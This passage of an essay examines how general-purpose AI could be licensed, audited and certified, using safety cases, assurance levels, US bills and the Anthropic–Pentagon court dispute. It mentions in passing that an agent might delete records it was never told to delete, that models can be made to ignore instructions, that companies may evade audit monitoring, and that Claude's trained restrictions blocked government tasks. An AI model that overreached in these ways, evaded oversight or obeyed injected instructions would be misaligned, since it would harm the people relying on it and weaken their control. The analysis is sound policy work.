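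Putting the duty on whoever chose the new use makes sense, because nobody else may know about it. But that company may be unable to get the evidence it needs. Under Article 25 of the Act, the original provider normally has to share technical information with the new provider, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In the Copilot example, the company would have to show that the system is fit for hiring without any right to see how Microsoft built it. The exception should at least discourage companies from using the system for hiring.

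The list of high-risk purposes also has gaps. The backup agent probably isn't on it, since software that only stores records usually doesn't count as a medical device, and the entry on critical infrastructure covers things like water and electricity supply. If it isn't, no one would have to show a European authority anything about deletions, however many patients depended on the records.

### Permission before release

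Another answer is to require a licence for the model. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective.

The best argument for licensing general-purpose models is that some harms don't depend on what the buyer says the model is for. If a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, everyone who gets the model gets that help, and a developer that has published the model's parameters can't take them back. Damages paid afterwards would be little use to the victims. Licensing also gives developers more reason to test for harms. Drug companies run expensive trials largely because they can't sell a drug without them, whereas a developer that can release a model at any time may prefer not to look too hard for evidence that it is dangerous.

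Critics can ask what the developer would have to prove. The FDA weighs a device's probable benefits and risks for the patients who will use it, and no such group exists for a model that anyone can use for anything. A licensing agency could make the task manageable by listing a few severe harms, but its licence would not cover ordinary failures such as a deleted record. The agency would also rely heavily on evidence that a model can't do something, which testers find hard to provide. And if developers need a licence only at release, they can already be running the model inside the company without one.

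Review also takes time. At the growth rate that METR measured, a model that spent a year in review would have about a tenth of the time horizon of the newest models when it was approved. Small developers may not have the money to wait that long. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but they are hard to justify if the concern is that it writes poor business letters.

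Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but developers would have to prove different things under each.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | What a developer would have to prove |
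|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Before release, that the model meets the regulator's standard |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | No fixed claim, though it may have to answer evidence that a model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Nothing about single actions in advance, but it would have to pay for some that do harm |

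The MONITOR Act comes closest to the approval of drugs and devices, and how much it achieved would depend on the standard for approval. If the regulator asked whether a model could greatly help someone make weapons, approval would be a finding about what the model can do. If the regulator asked how often the model causes harm in use, the developer would need to know the mix of uses before the model was in use.

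Of these provisions, only liability under the SAFE AI Act concerns a particular occasion. If the backup agent wiped a neighbouring clinic's volume without being told to, the clinic might be able to claim damages from the model's developer, even if nobody could have predicted the failure. That gives developers a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has listed, but it doesn't restore the clinic's records. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and at METR's rate time horizons would grow about 32-fold in that time.

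### Arguing for one deployment at a time

When a model has no single intended use, a safety case requires the developer to choose a context and argue that the system is acceptably safe there. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set the goals, and the people who built and ran the plant had to show how they met them.

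*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers templates for such arguments. A claim can be a plain assertion, a constraint or a statement about what the system can do, and an argument must connect each claim to its evidence. For the backup agent, the vendor might assert that no more than one job in 100,000 destroys a needed record, and support this with test runs. The vendor might also add the constraint that the agent can't permanently erase a file within 90 days, backed by an inspection of the storage system.

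The templates also allow comparison with whatever did the job before. If technicians used to delete old backups by hand, the vendor could argue that the agent loses records no more often than they did. Hospitals may find this easier to judge than an absolute rate. But often nobody certified the old method, so an agent that is no worse than the technicians may still not be good enough.

Habli and colleagues propose separate but connected arguments for the general-purpose model, for any model trained for a specific task, and for the whole system in its setting. They point out that a general-purpose model can't cause harm on its own. Even a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon needs a user with bad intentions and the right materials. But this doesn't justify developers leaving safety to their customers. If a model gives out dangerous instructions too easily, its developer can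 fix the problem in every product at once, while a customer can fix only its own product.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Reviewing each stage suits a general-purpose model quite well, because each stage has its own users, tools and safeguards. A safety argument that relies on a sealed research network no longer holds once employees can use the model on the company's own code. But release still covers a very wide range of settings. OpenAI can argue about the filters on its own service, but not about a hospital's storage volumes it doesn't know about. OpenAI also judges its own argument unless it lets outsiders challenge the case, as DeepMind's reviewers did.

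Safety cases can turn into paperwork, as the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan found they had. Habli and colleagues cite that review and acknowledge that critics see no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Industries have adopted them mostly because the idea seems sensible.

Locherer and colleagues suggest using **safety performance indicators** to monitor whether an argument's claims still hold, rather than to measure the product's general quality. For a system that detects people near a machine, an indicator might trigger an alarm when the system misses somebody in five successive video frames. The backup agent's vendor could count the restore requests that fail because the agent deleted the last copy. At one loss per 100,000 jobs, 400 hospitals running 50 jobs a day each should together see about six losses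 in 30 days. An alarm set at twelve losses would go off by chance in only about one in 50 such periods, but about 19 times in 20 if the true rate had tripled. The count leaves out any loss where nobody asks for the files.

### How far to trust an auditor

A hospital or regulator that reads a safety case also needs to know how closely anyone has checked it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four **AI Assurance Levels** (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The level describes how much confidence the audit justifies, not how safe the company's systems are, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

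| Level | Time and access | Example of a finding | What auditors could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly through the interface customers use | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and some access to the model's internals | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release rule | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
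| AAL-3 | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, including checks on the computer hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody knows about yet | Several million dollars a year |

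Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. As of January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

The example findings concern a dangerous ability or whether a company does what it promised, and none concludes that a system is safe for a given use. This makes them suitable for a general-purpose model, since a developer's honesty and care matter to every customer. But a hospital could read an excellent AAL-3 report and still not know whether the backup agent handles its storage correctly. To cover both general and specific concerns, NTIA suggested common standards for all AI, with extra modules for each sector or type of model. It also noted that auditors can more easily reach a yes-or-no answer when they check whether a system performs as its maker says, within stated limits. A vendor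 could exploit this by claiming very little, so buyers should read the claim before relying on the audit.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

All these approaches require someone to set the conditions of use, and a developer and its customer may disagree about them. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, have been in court over such a disagreement since March 2026.

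The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute over military use of Anthropic's model Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

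Anthropic said it based its limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. This is a design-level claim, and the maker may well have the best evidence for it. On surveillance, Anthropic worried partly about reliability, because Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and partly that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. A customer could accept a supplier's judgement about what its product does well and still think the law is a matter for Congress.

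The department held that the military, which answers for its operations, must decide how to use its tools within the law. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers hadn't raised them and would never hold a veto. According to a senior official, Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company in real time to ask for exceptions, but a commander under fire can hardly wait for a supplier to answer. The department also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable the model during an operation.

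"All lawful uses" is a rule about authority and doesn't describe the conditions under which a model works. Whether an autonomous attack is lawful depends partly on whether the weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, which someone has to test. If the department sets the conditions alone, it still needs to know where the model fails, while a supplier setting them alone can't see the operation and may choose limits that are too cautious or out of date.

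Two federal courts have reached opposite results on two designations made under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The court also found that the usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery, and the department tested each new model before using it. The government remained free to choose another supplier.

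In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority stressed that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute about whether the contract allowed using Claude in a military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would "perform as needed and intended". In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. The wording of the laws may explain some of the difference between the rulings. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person".

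Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government was expected to appeal the California decision, according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

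The courts are deciding whether the government's measures were legal, which doesn't settle who ought to set the conditions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable". His concern supports both the department's wish for a supplier it trusts and Anthropic's view that Claude shouldn't select human targets. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so changing suppliers wouldn't solve the unpredictability. Both sides would need much the same evidence about which military tasks the model does badly and how often.

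### A certificate for the backup agent

Suppose the backup agent's vendor builds it on a general-purpose model from another company. A single "safe for hospital backups" certificate would mix claims that different people have to support. It would be clearer to separate the claims about the model, the system the vendor builds around it, and the deployment in a particular hospital.

| | What the certificate could say | Who can support it | What would void it |
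|---|---|---|---|
| Model | This version passed named tests of how it follows instructions and reports its own errors, and an AAL-2 audit confirmed the results | The model's developer and its auditors | A new version, further training, or a discovery that undermines the tests |
| System | With this model, these instructions and these tools, and with a person confirming deletions, at most one job in 100,000 destroys a needed record on five named types of storage (95% confidence) | The vendor, through tests of the whole agent | A change to the model, instructions, tools or filters, or a new type of storage |
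| Deployment | This hospital has confirmation on, trained staff on every shift and a tested way to restore any file for 90 days after deletion | The hospital, through inspection and drills | Unattended running, a shorter recovery period, untrained staff, or a new task for the agent |

Brundage and colleagues warn that components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined. An agent might combine a model that correctly refuses to delete any file it has identified as open with a storage tool that correctly lists every open file. But if the tool lists files under a volume's new name and the model looks for the old one, the agent will delete files that staff are using. Each part passes its own test, and only a test of the complete agent on a renamed volume would reveal the fault.

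Separating the claims also makes it easier to see what survives a change:

- **The developer replaces the model.** The failure rate no longer has support, and the vendor needs another 300,000 clean runs. At ten cents each, they cost $30,000. The 90-day recovery period still holds, because the storage system enforces it.
- **The vendor rewrites a paragraph of the agent's instructions.** This looks trivial, but it may change which files the agent treats as duplicates, so the failure rate lapses here too until the vendor repeats the tests.
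- **A hospital turns off confirmation at night.** Its own deployment certificate lapses. The findings about the model and the system remain true, and other hospitals can still rely on them.
- **A hospital asks the agent to tidy staff mailboxes.** The model may be quite capable of this, but no test of the system covered it.
- **A researcher publishes a way to make the model ignore its instructions.** No part of the agent has changed, yet the tests now show less than they seemed to.

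Changes like these are common. Brundage and colleagues call the result **configuration drift**, and their examples include new tools, looser filters and different rules for choosing which model handles a request. If an agent has eight such parts and each changes twice a year, something changes about every three weeks, which is about as long as the shortest audits take. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails, with software monitoring the fastest changes. For foreseeable updates, the vendor could also agree on the tests in advance, as makers of medical devices do in change control plans.

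Certifying fewer versions would help. If the vendor supports three models, lets hospitals switch four tools on or off and works with five types of storage, there are 3 × 16 × 5 = 240 combinations. Testing each one 300,000 times would take 72 million runs and cost $7.2 million. With one model and one set of tools, five combinations would remain, and testing them would cost $150,000. Hospitals would lose some choice, but they would know that somebody had tested the version they were running.

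The vendor could also pay the developer to keep the model fixed. The Pentagon had this protection, since the Claude models on its systems couldn't change unless someone installed a new one. But a fixed model's faults also remain, and its developer may eventually stop supporting it. If the developer can replace the model at any time, the certificate should require the vendor to detect each new version, tell the hospital and stop deletions until the agent has passed its tests again.
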